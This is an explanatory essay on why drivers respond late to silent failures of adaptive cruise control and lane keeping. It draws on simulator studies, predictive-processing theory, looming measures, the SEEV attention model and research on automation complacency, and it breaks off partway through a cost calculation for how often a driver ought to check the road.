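# Prediction and expectancy in responses to unexpected automation failures

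## Silent failures, alerted handovers and the delay to be explained

A silent automation failure is one that comes with no alert, so the person supervising the machine has to notice it unaided. Researchers have studied these failures mostly in cars with driver assistance, where drivers often respond late, sometimes while looking straight at the hazard. Most explanations of the delay start from what the driver expected to happen.

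In a typical silent failure, a driver has been on the motorway for half an hour with adaptive cruise control on. Each time the car ahead has slowed, the system has slowed the driver's car and kept the gap. Then the car ahead brakes again and the system does nothing, with no chime or warning light. The driver's car continues at 100 km/h, and the only sign of trouble is that the car ahead looks larger and larger.

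Bianchi Piccinini, Lehtonen and colleagues, in *How do drivers respond to silent automation failures?*, tested silent failures in a driving simulator. The 49 drivers in their analysis followed a van at 100 km/h, 2.5 seconds (about 69 metres) behind it. The van braked six times during the drive. The third and sixth times, the cruise control did not react, and the car held its speed until the driver stepped in. If the van slows at 3.5 m/s², the middle of the three rates used for the failures, and the driver does nothing, the vehicles collide after about 6.3 seconds, so the driver has to notice, decide and brake within that time.

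### What the systems do and what they ask of the driver

Adaptive cruise control works the pedals. The driver sets a speed and the system holds it, but it also tracks the vehicle ahead, eases off or brakes when it comes up behind something slower, and accelerates again once the road is clear. Ordinary cruise control only holds the speed, so its driver has to brake for every slower car. Lane keeping works the steering wheel: a camera picks out the painted lines, and the system makes continual small corrections to hold the car between them. (Manufacturers also sell a weaker function under a similar name, which only nudges the car back when it is about to drift out.)

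The standard terms for driving automation come from SAE International, an engineering association that writes technical standards for vehicles. Its scale runs from Level 0, no driving automation, to Level 5, full automation. Adaptive cruise control is Level 1 on its own and Level 2 when combined with continuous lane keeping. A Level 2 car may steer, brake and accelerate for an hour without any help, but the driver still has almost all the same duties. In its public chart of the levels, SAE (2021) tells the Level 2 driver "you must constantly supervise these support features" and to steer, brake or accelerate as needed. At Level 3, the instruction changes to "when the feature requests, you must drive".

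Those two instructions differ more than they seem to. SAE International's *J3016* (2018), an earlier edition of the standard behind the chart, defines supervising as monitoring the system's performance, responding when it does something inappropriate, and doing whatever part of the driving it leaves undone. A Level 3 driver need only be receptive, meaning able to turn attention to an alert when one comes, just as a person who becomes aware of a telephone ringing was not necessarily monitoring it. A driver at Level 1 or 2 is supposed to catch the problem without waiting for an alert. Monitoring does not require staring at the road constantly, though, since according to the standard, ordinary drivers look away briefly to tune a radio or read a sign and still see enough to drive competently.

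### Why some failures come without an alert

An alerted handover is a transfer of control that the automation announces with a takeover request. In SAE's example, a Level 3 car that loses one of its radar sensors issues the request, slows down, and keeps driving for several seconds while the driver gets ready. In a silent failure, the driver gets no request and does not have those seconds to prepare.

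The automation levels do not perfectly separate silent failures from alerted handovers. A Level 1 steering system with a dead camera may show a message and switch off at the same moment, so the driver gets an alert but no grace period. Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020) also point out, in *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, that a failure is effectively silent if the warning icon is outside the driver's field of view.

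Requiring an alert every time would not solve the problem, because the car may be unable to give one. Mole and colleagues list three situations in which this may happen. The system may have malfunctioned, reached a limit that it cannot detect, or misclassified or missed an object, as happened with a truck in a 2016 Tesla crash. Their example for steering is a system that loses one edge of the lane and starts following some other marking on the road. By its own measurements, the system is still steering well, because it treats that marking as the edge of the lane. Automation can only alert the driver to a problem that it has detected, and in these cases the fault that impairs the driving also prevents the system from detecting the problem.

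Some silent failures are also partly a design choice. *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (2026), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, covers two crashes of Ford cars running a hands-free Level 2 system. Above 65 mph, the adaptive cruise control in these cars does not slow down for a vehicle that its sensors have never registered as moving. Ford chose this because the sensors can mistake a distant sign or bridge support for a stopped car, and braking suddenly for no reason endangers the traffic behind. The owner's manual does not mention the 65 mph cut-off, so a driver could see the system brake smoothly behind slowing traffic for months and have no reason to suspect that it would not slow down for a stationary car above that speed.

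In both crashes the Ford hit a stationary vehicle at more than 70 mph, and the recorders showed no braking or steering by the driver or the car before impact. Neither crash is a clear example of the problem, though. In the San Antonio crash, the driver spent most of the last five seconds looking at the central screen and glanced at the road for at most 0.4 seconds in total. Nobody knows whether a collision warning sounded, because the module that should have recorded it saved no data from the crash. In the Philadelphia crash, the NTSB attributed the driver's failure to respond to alcohol, possibly worsened by cannabis, and to distraction, probably by a phone.

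Better sensors or a more sensitive alarm would turn some silent failures into alerted ones, but a more sensitive alarm would also produce more false alarms for bridges and signs. No setting eliminates silent failures, because the system will always misclassify some situations with high confidence.

ISO and SAE International's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021) defines a "system failure" as a malfunction and excludes passing lapses that come from the design limits of a Level 1 or 2 system. On that definition the Ford's cruise control did not fail in San Antonio, since it did what its designers meant it to do. Mole and colleagues use "failure" more widely, for any case in which the automation stops driving safely and gives no alert. The wider sense suits the study of drivers better, because the driver has the same few seconds and the same view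 of the road whether the radar broke or was never going to respond.

### Measuring a late response

The obvious measure is response time, the interval between the start of a problem and the start of the driver's reaction. As Liu, Engström and Markkula note in *Automated Brake Onset Detection in Naturalistic Driving Data*, measuring it requires both a stimulus onset and a response onset. In an alerted handover, the stimulus onset is the moment the alert sounds. In a silent failure, the experimenter has to choose one. Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues measured from when the van began to brake, and Mole and colleagues from when they added a small constant error to the car's rate of turn. There was little for a driver to see at either moment, so part of every response time to a silent failure is time in which the evidence was still too faint to act on. Equal response times to an alert and a silent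 failure therefore don't indicate equal performance.

Response time also leaves out how much danger the driver was in. Two other measures put that back.

Time to collision is the time until two vehicles would touch if both kept their present speeds. One second after the simulated van starts to brake at 3.5 m/s², the time to collision is still about 19 seconds. It falls to about 5 seconds after three seconds of braking and about 1.5 seconds after five. A driver who brakes two seconds later than another may therefore have lost most of the margin, because each second of delay matters much more late in such a failure than early on.

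The equivalent measure for steering is time to lane crossing, the time until the car would leave its lane, or the road, if the driver did nothing. Mole and colleagues graded their steering failures this way. In one failure, the car would have reached the road edge 4.7 seconds after the fault began, so a driver who took over after 2 seconds still had 2.7 seconds left. With a fault that put the car off the road in 2.2 seconds, the same response would have left only 0.2 seconds.

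These quantities describe the road. What reaches the driver's eye is looming, the growth of an object's image on the retina as the gap to it closes. Write θ for the angle that the car ahead takes up in the driver's view, and dθ/dt for the rate at which that angle grows. Their ratio is called tau:

τ = θ / (dθ/dt)

Suppose the car ahead is 1.8 m wide and 30 m away, and the gap is closing at 5 m/s. For small angles, θ is approximately width divided by distance, so θ ≈ 1.8 / 30 = 0.06 radians, or about 3.4 degrees. θ grows at a rate of width times closing speed divided by distance squared, which is 1.8 × 5 / 30² = 0.01 radians per second. Tau is then 0.06 / 0.01 = 6 seconds, which matches the time to collision calculated from distance and speed, 30 / 5 = 6 seconds.

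The values match because the width appears in both θ and dθ/dt and cancels, leaving distance over closing speed. A driver could in principle get the time to collision from the growing image without knowing the car's width, distance or closing speed. Researchers often use the inverse, 1/τ, because it rises as the situation becomes more urgent. In the example it is about 0.17 per second.

Two limits matter for silent failures. First, the rate of growth falls with the square of the distance, so the image of the same car closing at the same 5 m/s from 60 m away would expand only a quarter as fast. A long following gap therefore gives the driver more time but a weaker signal. Second, tau equals the time left only if the closing speed stays constant. While the car ahead is still braking, the closing speed keeps rising, so tau overestimates the time left. Three seconds into the simulated failure,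 tau is about 5 seconds, but the crash is only 3.3 seconds away if the driver does not respond.

Looming seems to govern braking on real roads. Markkula and colleagues (2016), in *A farewell to brake reaction times?*, analysed recordings of 116 rear-end crashes and 241 near-crashes and found that drivers' braking depended strongly on how urgent the looming was. This fits poorly with the traditional assumption that each driver has a fixed reaction time.

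### The puzzle

Predictive processing, an influential idea in neuroscience, holds that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and responds mainly to errors in those predictions. Engström, Bärgman and colleagues (2017) applied it to driving in *Great expectations*. Taken at face value, the idea suggests that people should be good at catching silent failures. If the cruise control has braked every time, the driver has learned to expect it. A failure to brake differs from that prediction more than almost anything else on the motorway, so it ought to stand out.

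In the simulator study, drivers braked later when adaptive cruise control failed than when they drove with ordinary cruise control and did all the braking themselves. They had every chance to be ready. All of them drove with ordinary cruise control first, so they had met six braking events before the adaptive system first failed, each behind the same kind of white van on a stretch where the road had narrowed to one lane. They also had little time to grow complacent, since the adaptive system had handled only two braking events in the main drive before its first failure. Yet in a questionnaire afterwards, 9 of the 49 drivers reported noticing no failure, although the system had failed twice in about 25 minutes. These nine may still have seen the van, because a driver who braked in time could have taken the episode for normal operation.

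Three views could explain the delay. The first is that drivers brake in response to prediction error, the mismatch between predicted and actual looming, weighted by how certain (how "precise") the prediction is. A driver who is counting on the system to brake would then have little to react to at first. The second is that expectancy governs where people look. Drivers would learn where and when trouble usually appears and look accordingly, so they would make few checks around the moment of failure if the system had given no trouble before. The third is that drivers brake once accumulated evidence from a noisy visual signal, such as looming, reaches a threshold. They would then respond late whenever the signal is faint, slow to grow or given little weight.

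## The view that drivers respond to prediction errors

If drivers brake in response to prediction error, they act only when the image of the car ahead grows faster than they expected. This matters for silent failures because a driver using adaptive cruise control expects the image to grow somewhat whenever traffic slows, and the start of a failure looks much like the start of a normal braking event.

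Predictive processing is a theory of the whole brain. Engström and colleagues presented their work as a first attempt to apply it to human factors, the study of how people work with machines.

### How the brain predicts its input

According to predictive processing, the brain starts with a prediction and uses the senses mainly to check and correct it. In the traditional account, light first reaches the eye, the brain then works out what is there, and the person decides what to do.

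The predictions come from a generative model, the brain's learned model of how states of the world produce sensory input. A driver's generative model includes how a braking car produces an expanding image on the retina. The brain has no direct access to the other car's brakes, only to the image and a model of what tends to cause such images. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (Dinparastdjadid, Supeene and Engström, 2023) distinguishes the generative model from the generative process, the way the world actually produces the input. The model only approximates this process and is sometimes wrong.

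A prediction error is the difference between predicted and actual input, and the brain can cancel it by revising the prediction or by acting to change the input. For example, when a driver follows another car, the driver's model predicts a constant gap, so it predicts no looming (growth in the image of the car ahead). If the car ahead slows, its image starts to grow. The driver can revise the prediction by accepting that the gap is closing, or can brake, which stops the looming and makes the original prediction true again, and people usually do both.

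The theory treats even the leg movement as a response to prediction error. A prediction that the foot will press the brake does not match the foot's actual position, and spinal reflexes remove the mismatch by moving the foot. "Prediction" here therefore includes what most people would call an intention.

The generative model has levels. Low levels predict details over the next moment, such as looming or the feel of the steering wheel. Higher levels predict how a whole situation will develop, for example that the car ahead will slow for a junction, and these predictions shape the ones below. When a low level can't account for an error, the error passes upward. Engström and colleagues give the example of a driver who means to go straight on but is in a lane for right turns only. The light is green, so the driver sets off, and other drivers start honking. The green light doesn't explain the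 honking, but a new belief at a higher level, "I'm in the wrong lane", does, and the error disappears.

Drivers can revise a prediction in a moment, but learning, which changes the generative model, is slower. Each error adjusts the model a little, so frequent, consistent regularities come to produce strong predictions. In lane keeping, for example, the lane markings and the car's response to the wheel are so regular that experienced drivers steer about as well with a mentally demanding second task as without one.

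### Surprise and precision

The theory's measure of a failed prediction is surprise, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened:

surprise = −log P(observation)

Surprise is measured in bits when the logarithm is to base 2. If a driver's model puts the probability of the car ahead braking at one half, and it brakes, the surprise is 1 bit. If the model puts the probability of the cruise control failing to respond at one in a thousand, and it fails, the surprise is about 10 bits. Surprise in this sense does not require anyone to feel astonished. It depends on the observer, so the same event can have a surprise of 10 bits for one driver and 1 bit for another who has read about the fault.

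Predictions also differ in how certain they are. Precision is the inverse of variance, so a prediction that allows for only a narrow range of outcomes has high precision. The brain weights each error by precision:

precision-weighted error = (observed − predicted) / variance

This resembles a statistical test, where a difference between two groups counts for more if the measurements vary little. Engström and colleagues use the example of steering in fog. The lane markings near the car are still clear but the distant bend is blurred, so it makes sense to steer by the markings and give little weight to apparent changes in the bend.

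If the prediction follows a bell curve, surprise and precision fit together in one formula:

surprise = (observed − predicted)² / (2 × variance) + ½ log(2π × variance)

Suppose a driver predicts looming (1/τ) of 0.05 per second and the actual value is 0.11, an error of 0.06. If the standard deviation of the prediction is 0.06, the first term is 0.5. If the driver is more certain, with a standard deviation of 0.02, the first term rises to 4.5. The second term falls by only 1.1, so the same error is much more surprising to the more certain driver.

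Precision also determines when people take epistemic actions, which are actions meant to gather information and reduce uncertainty. In a dark room, people feel along the wall for the door unless they know the room well enough to walk straight to it. A driver checks the mirror before overtaking because the prediction "I will overtake safely" is too uncertain without that check.

### The exiting truck

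Engström and colleagues based their main driving example on a near-crash from recordings of everyday driving. A driver comes up behind a truck that is slowing and about to leave the road. The truck's image grows quickly enough to suggest a collision, but the driver doesn't brake. In many similar situations, the vehicle ahead has been out of the way in time, so the driver's model predicts strong looming that soon goes away. At first the looming matches this prediction, so there is no prediction error for the driver to respond to.

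This time another vehicle, which the driver hasn't noticed, is blocking the truck, and the truck stops in the middle of the road. The looming continues past the point where the driver expected it to end. The prediction error is now large, and the driver has to brake or swerve with much less time left.

Something similar may explain 3 of the 30 heavy-vehicle crashes in an earlier analysis that Engström and colleagues cite. The drivers were on a motorway slip road with a stopped vehicle ahead. They kept their speed up to merge, apparently expecting a gap in the traffic, and found none.

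A conventional analysis would probably classify these drivers as slow to react. On the prediction-error account, they reacted promptly to an error that began late. The recordings don't show which description is right, because nobody measured what the drivers expected. Their expectation is inferred from their failure to brake, but a daydreaming driver would also have failed to brake.

If a driver predicts no looming, the prediction error equals the looming, so the driver should brake at the same moment whether responding to the error or to the looming itself. The theory can improve on a looming-only explanation only when drivers expect some looming, which happens with adaptive cruise control every time traffic slows.

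### Predicting what the automation will do

A driver who regularly uses adaptive cruise control learns what its braking looks and feels like. The car ahead slows and its image grows a little, then the driver's own car brakes, pressing the driver slightly against the belt, and the image stops growing. This sequence becomes part of the driver's generative model. According to Engstrom (2017) in *What does it mean to be in the loop?*, a driver without automation acts to keep the visual scene in line with the prediction, while a driver with adaptive cruise control only checks that it stays in line.

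Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues turned this into an equation for their simulator study. The looming prediction error at time t is

ε(t) = 1/τ (actual) − 1/τ (predicted)

In the model, a driver with ordinary cruise control predicts zero looming, while a driver with the adaptive system predicts the looming that would have occurred if the system had braked properly.

A simplified version of their scenario shows the effect. The van brakes at 3.5 m/s² from 69 metres ahead. Suppose a working system would start to brake equally hard one second later. During that first second the actual and predicted looming are identical, so the error is zero. After two seconds the actual looming is 0.11 per second, but the driver predicted 0.05 based on a working system, so the error is only about half as large as it is for a driver who predicted no looming. For the driver with the adaptive system, the error takes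 about another 0.7 seconds to reach 0.11. This delay comes entirely from subtracting the expected looming, not from any problem with the driver's eyesight or attention.

Some of the drivers' reports fit this view well. When asked what had first alerted them to a failure, 27 of the 49 said that the system had not braked, or had not braked adequately, and 12 mentioned the closing gap. One wrote, "I didn't feel or hear the car decelerate." But they answered after the whole drive, when they had been through two failures and had time to work out what went wrong.

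The equation also assumes that drivers know exactly how the system behaves. None of the participants used adaptive cruise control in their own car, and fewer than half had ever used it. A training session and two braking events seem too little experience for them to learn the system's braking to within a fraction of a second. They may have had only a rough expectation that the car would deal with the van. That expectation could still delay the drivers' braking, but not by the amount the equation gives.

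Engström and colleagues propose treating trust in automation as the precision of the driver's predictions about what the automation will do, although they accept that trust also has an emotional side. Schoeller, Miller and colleagues (2021), in *Trust as Extended Control*, define trust in nearly the same way for people working with robots. Users can't see the inner workings of a complex machine, so they have to infer them from its behaviour, and trust is high precision on the resulting beliefs. Too much trust leads people to rely on a machine in situations it can't handle, and too little leads them to leave a useful machine switched off.

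On this view, monitoring the automation is an epistemic action, worth doing as long as it reduces uncertainty. A reliable system leaves little uncertainty to reduce. If a driver thinks the system is as likely to fail as to work, a glance that settles the question gives 1 bit of information. If the driver thinks the chance of failure is one in a thousand, the same glance gives about 0.01 bits on average. So a driver who gradually stops checking need not be lazy or careless, because most checks are uninformative given what the driver believes.

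Kujala and Lappi (2021), in *Inattention and Uncertainty in the Predictive Brain*, describe how this might work from one glance to the next. While a driver looks away from the road, the range of places where the car might be gets wider, and the driver looks back when it becomes too wide to tolerate. A large error on looking back should make uncertainty grow faster the next time the driver looks away, so the next look back comes sooner. A run of small errors, such as the very long one produced by months of good automated driving, should have the opposite effect.

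Measuring information in bits leaves out the stakes. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a crash justifies a glance, even if the glance provides little information on average. Engström and colleagues answer that valuable information is simply the information that minimises surprise, presumably because people very strongly expect to avoid a crash. This makes the theory simpler but harder to test. SEEV, an older model of where people look, has separate terms for the value of information and for how much of it there is likely to be.

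### Four kinds of expectation mismatch

An expectation can be wrong about what usually happens or about how much it varies. Engström and colleagues use this distinction to separate four kinds of expectation mismatch.

In one kind, the driver's model is inaccurate and the event is common. Their example is drivers in Sweden and Finland who had learned to look left for traffic when turning right, and then hit cyclists coming from the right on new two-way cycle paths. An example with automation is the two fatal Ford crashes, where the cars had a cruise control that does not respond to some stationary vehicles at high speed. Stationary queues are ordinary on motorways, so a driver who expects the car to stop for them is wrong about a common situation. The same is true of a driver who doesn't know that adaptive cruise control can brake only up to a certain limit.

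A driver with an accurate model of the system can also be surprised by a rare event. Suppose a system brakes correctly thousands of times and then a sensor fails. The driver was right to confidently expect braking. Engström and colleagues call this "bad luck", since nobody who learns from experience can be ready for every extreme case. Knowing the system better would not have helped this driver much, but an independent emergency brake might have.

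In false certainty, by contrast, the driver is right on average but too sure. Engström and colleagues describe a steering system that works unreliably on snow. A driver who rarely meets snow has learned, correctly, that the system nearly always holds the lane. The driver is then just as confident on snow, where the system's performance varies widely and a failure is more likely than the driver expects.

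The last kind is false uncertainty, where things are more predictable than the person believes. Crashes fell significantly when Sweden switched from driving on the left to the right in 1967, although many people had expected them to rise. The number of crashes took two years to return to its old level. Engström and colleagues suggest that drivers no longer trusted their predictions and so took more care. The equivalent with automation would be a new owner who keeps a foot over the brake and checks the dashboard every few seconds on a road the system handles well. This is tiring and may lead the owner to stop using the system, but it protects well against a silent failure.

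Drivers become more confident in a system through ordinary use, whether or not that confidence is justified. A driver's generative model can learn only from situations the driver has met, and a hundred smooth stops behind moving traffic provide no information about how the system handles stationary traffic. Engström and colleagues therefore want the car to display its state and limits continuously, so that drivers can learn from how close the system comes to failing as well as from actual failures.

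Drivers also seem to learn from a single failure. In the simulator study, Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues found that drivers braked sooner the second time adaptive cruise control failed than the first. Drivers using ordinary cruise control didn't improve between the corresponding events, so practice at braking is unlikely to be the reason. But the second failure came only three braking events after the first, so the study can't show whether the improvement would have lasted a week.

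### Why the violated prediction does not stand out

Drivers respond late when the automation fails to brake, even though the failure contradicts what they have learned, partly because nothing contradicts it at first. In every normal braking event, the van slows and the gap begins to close, and the driver has seen this end well each time. A failing system produces exactly the same view until the moment when a working system would have begun to brake.

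Once an error arises, the driver may explain it away at a higher level of the model. "The system is braking late this time" explains the extra looming just as well as "the system has failed", and it fits much better with past experience. One participant recalled that "The system tried to brake" but left too little distance, although the system had not braked. The nine drivers who reported no failure may have interpreted the event in a way even more favourable to the system. Drivers could have constructed these accounts afterwards, so the reports are only suggestive, but we would expect such reports if drivers had interpreted the error as something that could happen while the automation still worked.

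A driver who isn't looking may also have no prediction error, because looming can't contradict a prediction if the driver doesn't see it. A confident driver has less reason to look. Engstrom calls not looking a selection problem and separates it from an activation problem, in which a tired or under-stimulated driver has the signal available but processes it slowly. A driver who is looking elsewhere needs a reason to look back, whereas a drowsy driver needs rest.

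Finally, the failure is the absence of an event. When a cruise control doesn't brake, the car continues as it was, so the driver sees no event with a clear beginning, such as a pedestrian stepping into the road.

The brain can respond to the absence of an expected event. Aurich, Widmann and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Correlates of Dynamic Predictions and Prediction Errors*, recorded the brain activity of 41 people who pressed either of two buttons. In most of the experiment, one button produced a click 80% of the time and the other 20%. When the usual click didn't come, the recordings showed a series of error responses. However, people could predict from each press exactly when the click was due. The experiment also suggested that the brain represents silence differently from sound. An unexpected click evoked the same early response whether people had good reason to expect silence or had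 no idea what to expect, and only later responses differed. Aurich and colleagues conclude that lower sensory levels don't explicitly represent predicted silence.

In a car, no signal marks the moment when the system should brake. Suppose a working system starts to brake one second after the van on average, with a standard deviation of 0.3 seconds, and that a driver goes only by whether braking has started. After one second without braking, the driver has learned very little, because a working system takes longer than that half the time. A driver who initially put the probability of failure at one in ten should consider failure more likely than not after about 1.4 seconds. A driver who started at one in a thousand should take about 1.9 seconds. If the timing were as exact as a click after a button press, both drivers would know almost at once that the system had failed. Irregular timing therefore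 lets a trusting driver go on believing for longer that the system is working.

### Does confidence make a failure easier or harder to notice?

This last result is hard to reconcile with the theory. According to the formula for surprise, a more precise prediction makes the same deviation more surprising, so a driver who trusts the system completely should notice a failure most readily. But in the calculation about missing braking, the trusting driver took longer. Engström and colleagues seem to need both claims. They write that errors against high-precision predictions get more weight, but also that high trust, which they define as high precision, makes drivers more vulnerable to rare failures.

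The way out is to separate two things that "precision" can refer to: how certain the driver's prior belief is, and how reliable the incoming signal is. The Kalman filter, a standard engineering method for updating an estimate from noisy measurements, keeps them apart. Kujala and Lappi mention it as a workable form of the brain's updating for simple (linear) systems. It updates a belief like this:

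new belief = old belief + K × (observation − old belief)

K = prior variance / (prior variance + signal variance)

K is the Kalman gain, the fraction of the prediction error that a driver adds to their belief. Suppose two drivers each estimate how far the automation's braking falls short of normal, in arbitrary units. Both believe the shortfall is 0, but one is unsure and the other is confident. Both then get a noisy observation of 3.

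| | Unsure driver | Confident driver |
|---|---|---|
| Prior variance | 1 | 0.01 |
| Signal variance | 1 | 1 |
| Surprise (natural logarithm) | 3.5 | 5.4 |
| Kalman gain | 0.5 | about 0.01 |
| New belief about the shortfall | 1.5 | 0.03 |

The observation surprises the confident driver more but barely changes their belief, because they can reasonably attribute a single odd reading to noise. Dinparastdjadid and colleagues distinguish surprise in the sense used so far from "Bayesian surprise", which measures how far the observation shifts the belief. Bayesian surprise is 1.2 for the unsure driver and 0.04 for the confident driver. Confidence therefore lowers Bayesian surprise even though it raises surprise in the first sense, and a driver who brakes only after concluding that the automation has failed depends on Bayesian surprise.

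Repeated readings eventually correct even a confident driver's belief. If the readings are independent and the shortfall stays the same, the unsure driver's belief gets halfway to the evidence after one reading and the confident driver's after 100. A clearer signal speeds this up. If the signal variance falls to 0.01, the confident driver's gain goes back up to 0.5. Looming becomes clearer as the gap closes, so confidence should delay the correction most at the start of a failure, when the van is far away and its image is hardly growing. Confidence should matter very little once the van fills the windscreen, but by then most of the time to brake has gone.

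A driver might still respond to surprise directly, without first deciding what caused it. *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025) describes a related computational model in which accumulated surprise triggers a new plan once it reaches a threshold. Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether surprise by itself makes people better at noticing things.

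*Violating statistical structure impairs detection of deviant and incidental events* (Ward, Simpson and Press, 2026) tested whether a big surprise briefly sharpens the senses, either immediately or after a short delay. People watched small patterns appear in roughly the same place on a circle and reported faint changes in the patterns or a faint ring at the centre. Without warning, the patterns jumped to another part of the circle. Across six experiments, people detected less after the jump, both at the new location and at the centre, at every delay tested. The impairment usually lasted for several trials, but people recovered after a single trial in an experiment where the location changed every 10 to 20 trials.

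*Violated predictions enhance the representational fidelity of visual features in perception*, by contrast, reports that people processed unexpected events faster and reproduced them more precisely. *Faster But Less Precise* also reports that people encode unexpected events more precisely, but finds that they respond faster to expected ones. Some of this conflict may come from the tasks, since spotting a faint flicker is different from reproducing something plainly visible. For a driver, noticing a failure quickly matters more than seeing it precisely, and the evidence on speed is divided. All of these experiments also used brief displays, whereas a silent failure unfolds over several seconds.

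Ward and colleagues found faster recovery where changes were frequent, which does fit the Kalman filter. The full filter adds some variance between readings in case the world has changed. Someone who has learned that change is common adds more variance, so their prior never becomes very certain and the gain stays high. The drivers who braked sooner in the second failure may have made the same adjustment.

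Separating the precision of the signal from the precision of the prior rescues the account, but also makes it easier to fit to any result. Unless the two are measured or manipulated independently, an early response could be attributed to a reliable signal and a late one to a precise prior. An experiment could give some drivers a system that fails once in ten braking events and others one that fails once in several hundred, then test both groups at short and long following gaps. If the account is right, drivers with the more reliable system should respond later at both gaps, and the difference between the groups should be larger at the long gap, where the looming is faint.

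## The view that expectancy governs where people look

A driver can miss the start of a silent failure by looking elsewhere, and a driver whose cruise control has always worked has little reason to keep looking at the road. This explanation is much older than predictive processing and comes from research on people who watch instrument panels. Its main claim is that people look at things about as often as they expect to learn something from them.

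### How often to look at a dial

*An Investigation of the Visual Sampling Behaviour of Human Observers* (Senders, Elkind and colleagues, 1966) treats looking as a way to reduce uncertainty. While someone looks away from a dial, the needle moves and their memory of its position fades. Their uncertainty grows until it passes some limit, and then they look back.

How soon that happens should depend on how fast the needle moves. According to the sampling theorem, a result from communications engineering, if the fastest movement in a signal repeats W times per second (the signal's bandwidth), someone who takes 2W evenly spaced readings per second can reconstruct the whole signal. An observer would therefore have to look every five seconds at a needle that swings back and forth at most once every ten seconds, and would not have to look at a needle that never moves.

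Senders and colleagues tested this on high-school students, who watched six dials with bandwidths from 0.03 to 0.48 cycles per second. The students pressed a switch whenever a needle went past 40 on a scale that ended at 50. After they had practiced for about ten hours, a camera filmed their eyes. Together, the six dials required 2.4 looks per second, and a look takes about 0.4 seconds, so the students had almost no time to spare.

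They looked more often at the faster dials, but the difference was smaller than the theory predicts. The researchers then repeated the test with more random signals and analysed the films of two students. These two looked at the fastest dial about 1.2 times per second, close to the predicted 1.3. The slowest dial needed a look only every 25 seconds, but they looked at it about every 5.5 seconds. Senders and colleagues attributed the extra looks to forgetting.

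In one session, the fastest dial was not working, so the student had spare time and spent it on extra looks at the other five dials. The slowest got about six times as many looks as the theory required. Reliable automation also gives people spare time, but they may not spend it checking as this student did. The student had nothing else to do, whereas a driver may have a phone and passengers.

The students also didn't need to reconstruct the signal. They only had to notice when a needle passed a limit, which is closer to what a driver does when supervising automation. For that task, the best time for the next look depends on the last reading. Senders and colleagues derive a rule for a signal that wanders randomly around zero. The observer should look again when

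ρY + nσ√(1 − ρ²) = L

Here Y is the last reading, L is the limit, σ is the signal's usual spread, and ρ is the correlation between the last reading and the present value. This correlation falls from 1 towards 0 as the reading gets older. The number n sets how much risk the observer accepts.

Suppose a car wanders around the centre of its lane with a standard deviation of 0.2 metres, and the driver wants to know if it drifts more than 0.3 metres to the right of centre. Let n be 2, for an accepted risk of about 2%, and let ρ fall as e^(−t/10), with t in seconds. If the car was centred at the last look, the next look is due after about 4 seconds. If it was already 0.2 metres to the right, the next look is due after 0.4 seconds. So a lane-keeping system that has the car centred every time the driver looks up gives the driver a good reason to look away for longer.

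The rule assumes that the car will keep wandering as it did before. If the steering fails just after a look, the driver's learned values of ρ and σ no longer apply, and four seconds may be far too long.

### The SEEV model

Bandwidth can't be the whole story, because people also care what the information is for. The psychologist Christopher Wickens and colleagues developed SEEV to predict where pilots look, and researchers now often use it for drivers. The letters stand for salience, effort, expectancy and value. The model scores how attractive each area is to look at:

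attractiveness = s·S − ef·EF + ex·EX + v·V

The capital letters are ratings of the area, and the lower-case letters are weights. Salience (S) is how strongly the area catches the eye, as a flashing light does. Effort (EF) is the work of moving the eyes or head there, so it makes looking less likely. Expectancy (EX) is how much new information the person expects to find there per unit of time, which is Senders's bandwidth. Value (V) is how much that information matters to the person's task.

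Gore, Hooey and colleagues (2009) built the model into NASA software that simulates human operators, where it directs the operators' attention. Wickens, Hooey and colleagues (2009) extended the model to predict whether pilots notice an unexpected event outside the centre of their vision, and compared its predictions with miss rates from 25 studies.

The table below compares the road ahead with a central screen, using invented ratings and setting every weight to 1.

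| | Road, manual driving | Road, reliable automation | Central screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salience | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Effort | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Expectancy | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Value | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Attractiveness | 10 | 6 | 4 |

If glances divide in proportion to attractiveness, the road gets 10/14 of them (71%) in manual driving and 6/10 (60%) with automation. Only expectancy has changed. The traffic moves at the same speed, but someone steering by hand constantly needs information from the road to make small corrections, while someone supervising only needs to check for problems, which are very rare.

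The drop is modest because the formula adds expectancy and value together, so the road still draws glances even when the driver expects to learn little from it. Engström and colleagues describe a version that multiplies the two to give an expected value. With the same ratings, the road's share of glances in that version falls from 88% to 63%. If the driver comes to expect nothing from the road, the adding version still gives it 56% of glances, while the multiplying version gives it only 25%. So the two versions differ most when the automation is very reliable, which is the case that matters here.

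### Is it a fault to check rarely?

Researchers call it complacency when people monitor automation too little. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) ran the best-known experiment, in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*. People did two flight-simulation tasks by hand while an automated system monitored the engine gauges and sometimes missed a fault. They caught about a third of the faults it missed when its reliability stayed constant, and about four-fifths when its reliability alternated between high and low. When they had only the gauges to watch, they caught nearly all the faults it missed.

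That last result suggests that people miss failures because their attention is elsewhere. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) make this argument in their review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*. On their account, complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one and people shift their attention to the tasks that seem to need it. They report that complacency affects both experts and beginners, and that simple practice doesn't remove it.

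In *Attention and Complacency*, Moray and Inagaki (2000) had already questioned the word "complacent". They argue that to call someone complacent, we have to show that the person looked less often than an ideal monitor would have. A missed failure doesn't show this, because an ideal monitor also misses some. One reason, according to Senders and colleagues, is that a person can look at only one thing at a time, so when two things need a look at once, one has to wait. Moray later used the term "eutactic" for monitoring at about the right rate, neither complacent nor overly sceptical.

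This reply is clearly right as a point of logic. Whether it excuses drivers depends on how often they ought to look, and a rough calculation gives some idea. Suppose the automation fails silently λ times per second on average, and the driver has w seconds after a failure in which to notice it. A missed failure does harm H on average, and each glance costs c. If the driver looks every T seconds, and T is longer than w, a look falls within the time available for only a fraction w/T of failures. The average cost per second is then

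c/T + λH(1 − w/T) = λH + (c − λwH)/T

T appears only in the last term. If c is larger than λwH, that term is positive and shrinks as T grows, so the driver does best never to look. If c is smaller, the driver does best to make T as short as is useful, which is w. There's nothing in between. The driver should look every w seconds if

λw > c/H

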